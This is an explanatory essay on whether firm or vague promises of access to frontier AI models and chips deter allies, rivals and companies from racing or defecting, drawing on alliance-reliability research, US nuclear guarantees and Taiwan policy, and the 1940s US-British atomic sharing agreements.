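# Whether credible commitments about access to frontier AI reduce racing and defection

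## What a promise of AI access is and when it changes behaviour

An access commitment is a promise by a state or a company about who may use frontier models (the most capable AI models) or the chips that run them, and on what terms. Governments make such promises to allies and occasionally to rivals. AI companies make them to customers, and also pledge to each other how fast they will develop AI. The main questions are whether a firm promise makes its recipients less likely to race for a frontier model of their own or to break ranks, and whether a vague promise works better or worse. Both questions became practical on 12 June 2026, when a US order against foreign users led one AI company to switch off two of its models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *United States government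 adopted export control directive to suspend access* dates the end of the order to 30 June.

Most countries buy access to frontier AI from others. The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind it, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Catching up is hard because the leaders keep adding computing capacity. In *Import Imperatives*, a guide for "middle powers" that want advanced AI but cannot make it, Anton Leicht observes that even their most ambitious projects aim at the capacity America had a year earlier.

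### What a supplier can take back

The value of a promise depends partly on what the recipient would still have if the supplier broke it. Most users have hosted access, meaning they send requests over the internet to a model running on the provider's machines, through a subscription or a programming interface (an API). The provider can end this within hours. Buying through an intermediary gives little protection. Customers who used the two models through the big cloud platforms in June lost access at the same moment as everyone else. The legal duty fell on the models' maker, as *Sovereign by necessity* explains, so the platforms could no longer sell access to them.

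A hosted user never holds the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the provider's infrastructure and, according to TRT World, can also strip out safety layers or retrain the system. A supplier who regrets handing over a copy can turn to contracts and courts but cannot switch the copy off.

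Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so releasing one is as firm a promise of access to today's model as a developer can make, but it doesn't commit the developer to publishing next year's. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, which makes open weights a decent fallback for many uses. Leicht doubts that a country should plan on more than that, because the companies that now publish good models, many of them Chinese, may stop once others depend on them.

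Another form of access is compute, the chips and electricity used to train and run models. A seller can refuse the next shipment of chips, but ordinary chips already installed in a foreign data centre keep working, so this pressure is slow. It is also broad, because a country can't use even open-weight models without chips to run them on. An importer can't stockpile AI answers as it can oil, so a shortage of compute affects it immediately when someone else owns the compute.

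American law has not distinguished between these forms consistently. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights. Three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had put remote use of cloud software outside export controls. The June order treated remote use of a model as an export, and a customer went to court over it. A foreign buyer of hosted access can hardly tell from the written rules when the US government may interrupt the service.

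### Allies, rivals and competing companies

Racing means speeding up development, or accepting more risk, for fear that someone else will get there first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety, and that this will do more damage as models become more capable. Defection means breaking an agreement, or leaving the group bound by it, while the others keep to it. What counts as racing or defection in practice depends on the promise's audience.

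An ally that doubts its supply of AI will continue may race, rushing into a national frontier programme it would otherwise have skipped. It may also defect by dropping the supplier's export rules or joining a rival camp. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint project of America's allies without America, and judges it much worse for them than inclusion in a US-led project, though useful as a bargaining threat. Hedging is far more common. A hedging ally pays for an alternative while still relying on the promise, and breaks no commitment by doing so. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) interprets South Korea's policy as hedging, in which Seoul delays, stays vague and keeps business open with both Washington and Beijing so that neither can easily pressure it.

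A rival instead fears what the leader will do with a lead, and an offer of chips or models matters mainly as part of a bargain over limits. Here racing means acceleration in the ordinary sense, and defection means secret work beyond an agreed limit. The temptation to defect depends on how soon the other side would notice. In the simple model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state that cheats first has close to an even chance of winning the race that follows if detection is quick, and a much better chance if it can build a lead unseen. A rival hedges by keeping its laboratories staffed and ready to resume work.

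Competing companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. A company that has pledged to slow down is defecting if it trains or releases a model while the others wait. It is hedging if it finishes its next model but holds off on releasing it.

A supplier can rarely make a promise to one country without others hearing it. Japan would welcome a guarantee that allies will always have the best American models, but China would see it as a plan to arm a coalition.

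### Why anyone believes a promise

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in future, and calls it credible when the other side believes that the promiser will uphold it. The theory of how to earn that belief comes from the study of nuclear deterrence and alliances. Its best-known author, the economist Thomas Schelling, put as much weight on reassurance as on threats. In *The Art of Commitment*, he points out that "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he also believes that he will not be shot for standing still. If he expects to be shot anyway, he may as well run. The threat and the assurance must both be credible, because together they give the target a choice.

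Cutting off supplies is an old way of applying the principle. In June 1945 French troops held the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more supplies until it left. The French depended wholly on those supplies, so they left. This was a pure case of conditional access because the recipient was dependent and the single demand had an obvious end point. Schelling warns that most demands for action are less clear. Someone told to "move back a mile" may wonder whether a demand for a second mile will follow, and only a long record of keeping one's word can settle that doubt. An AI supplier that uses access to win a trade concession this year will raise the same doubt about what it will demand next year.

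Power can make the difficulty worse. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable and more severe weaken the assurance that goes with it. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* traces belief in such assurances to the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. A supplier that gets better at cutting off access strengthens its threat, but buyers will want some reason to think that they will keep their access if they behave well.

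The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal that can make a promise credible. A promiser ties hands by making it more damaging to back out later, for instance by swearing an oath in public, and loses nothing if the promise is never tested. A promiser sinks costs by spending now, whether or not the promise is tested, as when a government mobilises troops. In the game analysed in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Tying hands works better because it changes the later choice between keeping and breaking the promise, while money already spent shows only that the promiser once cared. Tying hands has a drawback in AI too, since a supplier whose hands are truly tied cannot switch off a model even if it later has good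 reason to.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to the earlier two categories. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fall due in future whatever happens. Reducible costs are those the promiser incurs at once but can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds raised credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. A data centre that an AI company builds in an ally's country looks like a reducible cost if it pays for itself only while the service runs. If Quek's result also holds for governments, such an investment may reassure more than a larger sum spent on ceremony.

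A tied-hands commitment also works only if someone will punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach appeared to benefit the United States. Exporting companies are somewhat better enforcers of promises to allies, because they stand to lose their foreign business. Leicht estimates that a full cut-off would wreck the exporting country's credibility and the companies' viability for a long time.

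*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two fears among allies: abandonment, when a partner fails to honour its obligation, and entrapment, when a partner drags them into its own quarrel. For AI, abandonment means the supplier cuts off access. A supplier might be entrapped if a customer with guaranteed access uses the model against a neighbour, or guards it so badly that others steal it. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other, since an ally sure of support may become more reckless. Outsiders also judge a state by how it treats its allies. Schelling retells the story of the Romans, who left their Spanish ally Saguntum to Hannibal. When they later sought new allies nearby, the Volciani advised them to look where nobody had heard of Saguntum.

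### The case for vagueness and the case against

If firm support makes allies reckless and no support invites attack, a promiser might do best to keep its intentions unclear, as the United States has long done over Taiwan. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls the theory "dual deterrence": uncertainty about American intervention is supposed to restrain both Beijing and Taipei. Snyder explains why ambiguity is tempting in general. A weak, ambiguous commitment strengthens the promiser's bargaining position with its ally, while a firm, explicit one strengthens its position against an adversary.

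*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models this formally. In the model, declaring neutrality encourages Chinese aggression, while declaring that the United States will protect Taiwan tempts Taiwan to spend less on its own defence, which is a form of moral hazard. Deterrence is greatest under what Daniel Ellsberg called ambiguity, where neither China nor Taiwan can assign probabilities to what the United States will do. Each then prepares for the response it would like least, so China acts as if the United States would intervene and Taiwan acts as if it would not.

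The objections mostly concern how people read vague signals under strain. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that China now has the means and motive to use force, and that obscuring American resolve risks encouraging a miscalculation. Snyder thought a mixed message could lead to a better outcome than a consistent one, but also to a worse one, especially in conditions like those of 1914, when Britain tried to restrain its friends and deter Germany at the same time. Historians still disagree about whether a plain statement from London would have prevented the war. Schelling adds that vague limits attract small tests, each too minor to answer, though a promiser known to react unreasonably now and then may discourage them.

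A clear promise is also harder to make than it sounds. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* lists what a clear pledge would need: defined triggers, a stated response, the forces to deliver it, lasting political support, and conditions on Taiwan's own effort. A clear promise of AI access would need much the same. Access could erode without a dramatic breach, through higher prices, a weaker version of the model, or slower service when computing power runs short. Leicht sorts the importer's risks into price gouging, throttled supply and outright cut-off, and a promise that rules out only a cut-off would still allow the other two.

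A deeper problem with borrowing the Taiwan argument is that the protector there wants its friend to arm itself, and ambiguity encourages this by leaving help uncertain. An AI supplier that hopes to prevent a scramble of national programmes doesn't want its allies to prepare for the worst, because they would then build their own AI or hedge, which the promise was meant to make unnecessary. The supplier might still discourage misconduct near the line by being vague about exactly which misconduct would end a country's access. But if it is also vague about whether it will honour the deal with countries that behave well, it removes their reason to do so.

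### Rely, hedge or build: an illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that frontier access is worth 10 to an ally and that being cut off unprepared leaves it with 1. Its own programme would yield 4 after costs, whatever the supplier does. A hedge, such as a smaller domestic model and some spare chips, costs 1 and raises the cut-off payoff from 1 to 4. Let q be the ally's estimate of the probability that the supplier keeps its promise.

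| The ally's choice | Supplier keeps the promise | Supplier breaks it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | 10 | 1 | 10q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 9q |
| Hedge | 10 − 1 = 9 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 9q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 6q |
| Build | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The ally relies on the promise when 1 + 9q is greater than 3 + 6q, which means q is above 2/3. It builds its own when 3 + 6q is less than 4, which means q is below 1/6. Between those thresholds, it hedges. The upper threshold follows the logic of insurance, because hedging subtracts 1 from the ally's payoff in every case and adds 3 if access is cut off, so it is worthwhile once the chance of a cut-off exceeds one in three.

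The ally changes its behaviour only when q crosses a threshold. Raising q from 0.70 to 0.95 makes the ally better off but doesn't change what it does, whereas a drop from 0.70 to 0.60 leads it to seek a fallback. Without the option to hedge, the ally would compare 1 + 9q with 4 and build at any q below 1/3, so hedging prevents a new national programme when q is between 1/6 and 1/3.

Hedging or building reduces the supplier's influence. If a misstep by the ally would lower q by 0.1, an ally that relies on the supplier stands to lose 0.9, one that has hedged loses 0.6, and one that has built loses nothing. A hedge thus removes a third of the supplier's influence. If good and bad behaviour lead to the same q, the supplier has no influence in any of the three cases, which illustrates Schelling's point about assurances.

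If the promise is ambiguous, the ally may know only that q lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If it assumes the midpoint, 0.5, it hedges, because hedging is worth 6 and relying is worth 5.5. If it plans for the worst case, 0.1, it builds, because building is worth 4, hedging 3.6 and relying 1.9.

The example treats q as fixed, but real buyers try to change it. Chatham House, the London think tank, advises them to trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, predicts that countries will combine assured access with a domestic fallback, which is roughly the middle row of the table. It also predicts that they will look for leverage, such as scarce minerals or cheap energy, that would make a cut-off damaging for the supplier. The memo adds that such leverage may work only once, before the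 supplier finds another source. These are expert judgements about what governments are likely to do, and nobody has measured q.

The 4 for building is probably too high as well. Leicht thinks most middle powers would use up their money and still fall short of the frontier, and a programme begun on the day of a cut-off delivers nothing for years. The table also omits partial throttling and the possibility that one country's programme may frighten its neighbour into starting its own. It describes an ally that worries only about its own supply. Even when q is high, a rival or a competing company also has to consider what the other side will do with its lead.

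## Nuclear guarantees to allies

A nuclear guarantee is a promise by a nuclear-armed state to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States has made this promise to much of Europe and several countries in Asia, and has generally wanted those allies not to have their own nuclear weapons. Nuclear guarantees provide more evidence than any other kind of promise on whether a firm commitment stops a partner from developing a technology itself. Political scientists have also estimated how often states keep their promises to allies, but nobody has done this for AI suppliers.

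### How often states keep alliance promises

Studies in the 1980s found that when war came, states joined their allies only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, argued that this figure understated how reliable allies were, because many treaties apply only in particular circumstances. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for instance, obliged the United States to defend Pakistan only against communist aggression, so Pakistan's war with India in 1971 did not trigger that obligation. After checking what each treaty required, Leeds and her colleagues found that states had honoured 74.5 per cent of their commitments between 1816 and 1945.

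Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, used the same method but extended the data to 2003, and the figure fell to 50 per cent. The figure for defence pacts was lower, at 41 per cent. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research establishment, counts 59 tests of alliances in these data before 1945 and 43 from then on. Together, those counts and percentages imply that allies fought as promised in 36 of the earlier cases and only six of the later ones. On this coding, the United States has not fulfilled any defence commitment since 1945.

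Storm attributes the result mostly to which alliances enter the sample. A war between states counts as a test only if it causes at least 500 battle deaths within a year, so an alliance that deters every attacker never appears. Wars tested 53 per cent of active defence pacts before 1945 but only 19 per cent afterwards, and they never tested NATO in this sense. The American cases are also peculiar. In the 1969 "Football War" between Honduras and El Salvador, the United States had promised to defend both sides. In the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, it sent warships and escorted supply convoys, but an ally counts as taking part under the coding rules only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or loses 100 in battle.

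Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, tried several definitions of reliability on newer data and estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two centuries. Reliability after 1945 still looks lower, particularly for alliances with many members, though a few closely related cases account for much of the drop. The rate for alliance promises in general is probably higher than two-thirds, because attackers prefer victims whose allies look unlikely to help.

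### Whether alliances deter attack

A promise to defend an ally can also deter attack without ever being carried out. Leeds found in 2003 that states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked between 1816 and 1944. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011) reports that she and Jesse Johnson got the same result after extending the data to 2001. They also found that members of defence pacts were no more likely than other states to start an attack. Military coordination in peacetime seems to strengthen deterrence. Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes another study by Leeds and co-authors, in which states whose alliances required close peacetime coordination were 23 per cent less likely to become targets than states whose alliances required little.

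Other researchers dispute the basic finding. In *Unpacking Alliances*, Benson (2011) extended Leeds's 2003 analysis to the year 2000 and no longer found a deterrent effect for defence pacts as a single category. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers contend that such pacts provoke conflict. In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, Morrow reanalysed both camps' data and found some evidence that alliances provoke conflict when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they do.

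Nuclear alliances allow a more specific comparison between a public promise and weapons placed on the ally's soil. The promise ties the protector's hands, while the deployment is closer to a sunk cost. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser compiled data on foreign nuclear deployments from 1950 to 2000 and found that states with a formal nuclear ally were substantially less likely to be attacked. In a 2014 LSE article summarising the work, they concluded that public commitments deter more effectively than deployments, and that keeping American weapons in Europe therefore adds little to deterrence.

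That matches Fearon's theoretical result in favour of tying hands. But protecting allies was one of the main reasons nuclear states sent weapons abroad, so the hosts were probably already in more danger than other allies. If so, simply comparing hosts with other allies will make deployments look less useful than they were.

### Whether protected allies stop building

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) examines whether guarantees affect allies' pursuit of nuclear weapons, rather than how often allies are attacked. Using a statistical analysis of many countries and a case study of South Korea, it finds that states are significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons when they receive guarantees. This is the most direct statistical support for the idea that a credible promise can replace a national weapons programme.

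Some promises of protection may worry allies instead of reassuring them. Reiter, in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, agrees that protection can reduce a state's fear of abandonment and therefore its motive to build a bomb. But a threatened state may refuse some forms of protection, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its territory, for fear that they will drag it into a war. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that an ally that fully believes its protector would use nuclear weapons may start to worry that the protector will use them against the ally's wishes. The ally can respond by distancing itself from the protector, setting limits on it, or building up its own forces, possibly including nuclear ones. A more credible promise is therefore reassuring only if the ally also trusts the protector's judgement.

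The statistics also have a selection problem, because the allies most tempted to build nuclear weapons may be the ones that receive guarantees. In an invented example, only frightened states ever start a weapons programme, and a guarantee cuts their chance of starting one from 40 to 20 per cent. A protector gives guarantees to ten frightened states, and two of them start programmes. Among twenty states without a guarantee, five are frightened, and two of those start programmes. The rate is 20 per cent for the guaranteed states and 10 per cent for the others, so the guarantee looks harmful even though it halved the risk for the states that received it.

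The bias can also make guarantees look more effective than they are, if a protector makes promises only to states that have already agreed to go without a bomb. Causation may also run in reverse. *Securing guarantees* argues that a nuclear programme can win a stronger commitment from a great power, which gives an ally a reason to start one and then let its protector persuade it to stop. Similarly, a country could announce a national frontier AI programme to get better terms of access.

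Guarantees were one of several pressures that kept allies from building nuclear weapons. Since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, only a handful of countries have seriously pursued a bomb. A country that tries risks sanctions, discovery by international inspectors and perhaps a preventive attack. The statistical evidence supports the view that guarantees restrain allies, but it gives little basis for estimating how much an equally firm promise would achieve without those other pressures.

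### Firm and vague promises compared

Benson's main contribution was to sort alliances by what they promise. A *deterrent* commitment aims to keep an adversary from changing the status quo, and a *compellent* one aims to force a change. Either kind may apply unconditionally or only under stated conditions. A *probabilistic* commitment leaves open whether the protector will fight even after the agreed trigger, so it is the closest to an ambiguous promise. The data cover 172,196 observations from 1816 to 2000, each pairing a possible attacker with a possible target in a given year.

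| Type of promise | Terms | Number of commitments | Change in disputes, compared with no alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional compellent | Support in any war, including one the ally starts | 33 | Ally 249% more likely to start one |
| Conditional compellent | Force if the target refuses a specific demand | 19 | No clear change |
| Unconditional deterrent | Defence, including pre-emptive action against a threat | 64 | Ally 25% more likely to be a target |
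| Conditional deterrent | Defence if an adversary attacks | 139 | Ally 18% less likely to be a target |
| Probabilistic deterrent | Possible defence, with room for the protector to opt out | 64 | No clear change |

The 18 per cent reduction is modest in absolute terms, with the chance of a dispute in a given year falling from 0.63 to 0.52 per cent. The effect was larger for minor powers with a conditional promise from a major power. Their chance of suffering a violent dispute fell from 0.51 to 0.31 per cent. No other combination of promise and protector clearly reduced violence. Ambiguous promises were associated with roughly a third lower odds of nonviolent disputes against minor powers, but with no clear difference in violent ones.

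So a firm promise with a defined trigger did best, and one without conditions seems to have been worse than none. But leaders' reasons for choosing each kind of promise complicate the comparison. Benson had expected no consistent result for ambiguous promises, because vagueness weakens deterrence but leaders may also choose it for reasons that make conflict less likely, such as a fear of entrapment. Unconditional promises may look worse than they are, since leaders may make them when they already expect an attack. Britain's 1939 pact with Poland counts as unconditional because a threat to Poland's security could trigger it even without an attack. Britain signed it a week before Germany invaded, so its wording is unlikely to have caused the invasion.

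The categories also measure what a treaty states, which may differ from what an ally believes. Almost all American bilateral defence pacts oblige each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". On paper, Congress could therefore decline to act. American bases, troops and joint planning have made several of these promises far more convincing than their text.

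The most relevant comparison for whether a partner builds its own frontier AI is political scientist Neil Narang's study of alliances between nuclear states and non-nuclear clients. Clients in more precise and institutionalised alliances tended to spend less on defence and were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Both results suggest that clear terms and standing institutions make a client feel safer. An AI supplier that wants to prevent duplicate national programmes would like both results, though a protector that wants its allies to spend more on defence will dislike the first.

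Some evidence also favours vague promises. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* finds that less reliable alliances deter fewer disputes but make those that occur less likely to escalate. An ally that is unsure of support has more reason to settle.

### American ambiguity towards Taiwan

The best-known case of deliberate ambiguity dates from 1954, when Communist China began shelling Quemoy, a small island near the mainland that was held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The United States then signed a treaty with the Nationalists to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores and any other territories the two governments later agreed on. President Eisenhower left open whether the United States would fight for Quemoy and the other offshore islands. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called this "deterrence by uncertainty".

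The administration worried that a firm promise would let the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, drag it into a war with mainland China. The islands lay along the Chinese coast and both sides skirmished there, so Washington would have struggled to tell who had started a fight. Chiang had much less opportunity to exploit a firm promise covering Taiwan itself. Benson, in *Constructing International Security* (2012), draws the general lesson that the right commitment depends partly on how well the protector can observe the events that lead to war. A company that runs a hosted AI model can often see how a customer uses it and write its conditions accordingly, so it has less need for this sort of vagueness.

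Schelling thought that the loophole over Quemoy weakened the American threat. Benson replies that such criticism ignores the ally, whose behaviour the loophole was meant to restrain. The formal model in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* also relies on this point. It is much harder to establish whether the policy kept the peace, and Benson acknowledges that the peace between China and Taiwan may have had nothing to do with the American commitment.

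Ambiguity about a state's own weapons also affects whether it builds them. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and can keep a big power guessing by refusing inspections. The doubt gives the small power some of the deterrence that real weapons would provide, so it has less incentive to build them. This lowers the risk of proliferation, but the big power acts on poor information and may make a serious mistake. For example, Saddam Hussein left outsiders unsure about weapons he no longer had, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

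Baliga and Sjöström also let the small power send messages that carry no direct penalty, which can prompt inspections when the big power would benefit most from them. But a tough message makes inspection more likely, so states would have no reason to send it honestly unless something offset that drawback. In the model, tough messages must therefore come with a greater risk of arming. The result concerns secrecy about capabilities, so it doesn't support an AI supplier being vague about whether it will keep providing access. A closer AI parallel would be a country that hints at a secret frontier project to make others treat it more carefully.

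### West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan

Three allies came close enough to a weapons programme to test the guarantee, and in each case the promise of protection worked together with a threat. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy has argued that protecting an ally lets Washington coerce it, by threatening to abandon the ally if it goes nuclear and assuring it of protection if it gives up its weapons programme.

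West Germany renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons on its territory in 1954, as part of joining NATO. In 1956, the American press reported a Pentagon plan for deep troop cuts, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer began to doubt that American forces would stay. His government discussed joint nuclear development with France and Italy until Charles de Gaulle ended the project in 1958. In the following years, the United States offered its allies forms of nuclear consultation and sharing, but warned that an independent German force would endanger the alliance. West Germany could hardly risk the alliance with Soviet troops across the border. It signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

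South Korea's interest in nuclear weapons followed the American troop presence more closely, although the text of the defence treaty did not change during this period. President Nixon announced in 1969 that Asian allies should take more responsibility for their own defence, and by 1971 he had withdrawn one of the two American divisions in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant that could have supplied plutonium. American officials warned that going ahead would endanger the whole security relationship and support for South Korea's nuclear power industry. Seoul cancelled the French deal in early 1976. Interest in a bomb revived when President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining ground troops, and faded again after he shelved the plan and President Reagan reaffirmed the commitment.

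Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Under American pressure in 1976 and 1977, its government promised not to reprocess nuclear fuel and shut down sensitive work. The United States recognised Beijing in 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed a year later, leaving Taiwan with arms sales and a deliberately ambiguous American commitment to its defence. Some weapons research continued until 1988, when a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for America. The United States made Taiwan close the reactor at the centre of the effort. By then the United States had no formal guarantee to withdraw, but Taiwan still depended on it for arms and nuclear fuel.

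Some of these programmes had other causes besides doubts about protection. China's bomb would have alarmed Taiwan under any treaty. Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all went some way towards nuclear weapons while they had bilateral American guarantees. But an American threat to end the relationship had force only because the ally still valued the relationship and thought it could keep it by complying.

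### The renewed debate in 2026

Some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again asking whether "friendly" proliferation, in which American allies build their own nuclear weapons, would be so bad. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* traces a marked shift in the debate to 2023, when South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, spoke publicly about his country's ability to build nuclear weapons. North Korea's arsenal was the main cause, but doubts about the American nuclear guarantee also contributed. The Washington Declaration that year, which promised Seoul closer consultation on nuclear planning, calmed the debate but did not end it.

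American governments want to reassure allies but also want them to pay more for their own defence. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, observes that reassurance gives away a valuable bargaining tool, the threat to leave. In *Achieving Burden-Sharing* (2025), Blankenship distinguishes two ways of pressing allies. Retrenchment means reducing or delaying the help the United States will provide, including by withdrawing troops, while conditionality means threatening to abandon allies unless they increase their defence effort.

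In a survey conducted between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials and foreign policy experts in sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons on a five-point scale. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined an American president refusing to defend their country or pulling out all US troops, and to 2.18 when the president threatened not to defend it unless it spent more. It rose to 2.06 when they imagined that their country had simply decided to double its defence budget.

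These are small shifts in answers to hypothetical questions, and even the highest average is nearer to opposition than support. Schelling's account of assurances would predict this order, because an ally facing a conditional threat at least knows how to keep its protection. Most respondents also named the alliance with the United States as the main reason their government was not seeking a bomb. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* identifies an abrupt and unilateral weakening of American commitments as a particular concern. That would leave allies with no condition they could meet to keep their protection.

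### Where AI access differs

A protected ally benefits from its protector's bombs without using them. If safety is the main reason it wants a bomb, a credible guarantee replaces most of what a national programme would provide. A promise of AI access replaces less. It lets the ally use a frontier model, but the supplier still decides what to build next, collects the revenue and employs the people who know how to do it. An ally that wants an AI industry may therefore start its own programme even if it fully trusts the supplier to keep its word. Doing so also wouldn't break any treaty like the NPT. For both reasons, a promise of access would probably restrain allies less than the nuclear record suggests.

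In another respect, a promise of AI access should be easier to believe than a nuclear guarantee. A nuclear protector may have to risk its own cities to defend an ally's, while an AI company normally earns money by keeping its promise. The company's interests change when computing power is short or its government wants to keep the model in the country.

Allies also judge the two promises by different evidence. A nuclear guarantee isn't invoked in peacetime, so allies study troop levels and presidential speeches for signs of what would happen in a war. With AI access, they can see every day whether the service works, but years of good service reveal little about what the supplier would do in a crisis, when it might have its first serious reason to stop.

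Losing access to AI would also do damage sooner than losing a nuclear guarantee. An ally that loses its guarantee may suffer no harm for years, or ever, if no one attacks it, and South Korea had months to back down before it lost anything. A country that has built hosted AI into its hospitals and ministries would feel a cut-off the same day. The supplier could restore the service just as quickly, so it may be more willing to interrupt access over a minor dispute than a protector would be to abandon an ally under attack.

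## Sharing nuclear technology, from the 1946 cut-off to Atoms for Peace

The United States has also promised to share nuclear technology with other countries, which is closer to promising AI access than a guarantee of protection is. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt promised Britain a lasting share in atomic research, but Congress ended the sharing in 1946. From 1953, President Eisenhower and his successors offered reactors, fuel and training to much of the world, provided that the recipients used them only for peaceful purposes.

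### The wartime promises to Britain

By September 1941, as Andrew Brown recounts, Winston Churchill and his military chiefs had accepted scientific advice to develop a uranium bomb as fast as possible. Britain was the first state to decide to acquire one. It then joined its effort to the much larger American project. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister in 1945, later told President Truman that Britain had joined because it believed it could freely use what the Americans learned. Britain had meanwhile concentrated on radar and jet engines.

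Roosevelt and Churchill set out the terms of their nuclear cooperation in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully, but information about the design and operation of large plants would be shared only if a joint committee approved it as useful for finishing the bomb quickly. Churchill also let the American president decide what industrial benefits Britain would receive after the war. The agreement was therefore weakest on the engineering knowledge that Britain would need most once it had its own programme.

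A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders went further. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named for the project's code name, committed them to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died, American officials could not find their copy and had to ask the British for one.

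Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a third document in November 1945, calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within months, Truman and Attlee disagreed about what it meant. Attlee thought it covered the design of large plants. In a letter of April 1946, reproduced in his *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Truman replied that the wording was "very general" and that he would not have signed it if he had known Attlee's interpretation.

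Lovett's later testimony to Congress shows how much American officials also disliked the wartime terms. According to Gordon Arneson's State Department history, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, in 1946 they did not want plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. He adds that they thought the United Nations Charter might oblige them to register a new agreement, just as they were proposing international control of atomic energy. Meanwhile the two countries went on cooperating over uranium supplies, and Attlee complained that the Americans benefited most.

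The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), often called the McMahon Act, prohibited exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also set heavy penalties for passing secret data on weapons, nuclear material or power production to a foreign country. An international agreement could override these rules only if the Senate approved it as a treaty or Congress approved it after the Act. The wartime promises met neither condition. Britain could not regain access through good behaviour either, because international safeguards depended on other countries, above all the Soviet Union.

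### Why the promise failed

Churchill blamed the 1946 cut-off on secrecy. He told the Commons in April 1954 that he had shown McMahon the Quebec Agreement two years earlier, and that McMahon had replied that there would have been no Act if senators had seen it in time (Hansard, 1954). McMahon had also said publicly that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements. Churchill thought Attlee should have made sure the Americans considered the agreement before they legislated. Attlee answered that he could hardly have known the Truman administration was keeping it from its own senators.

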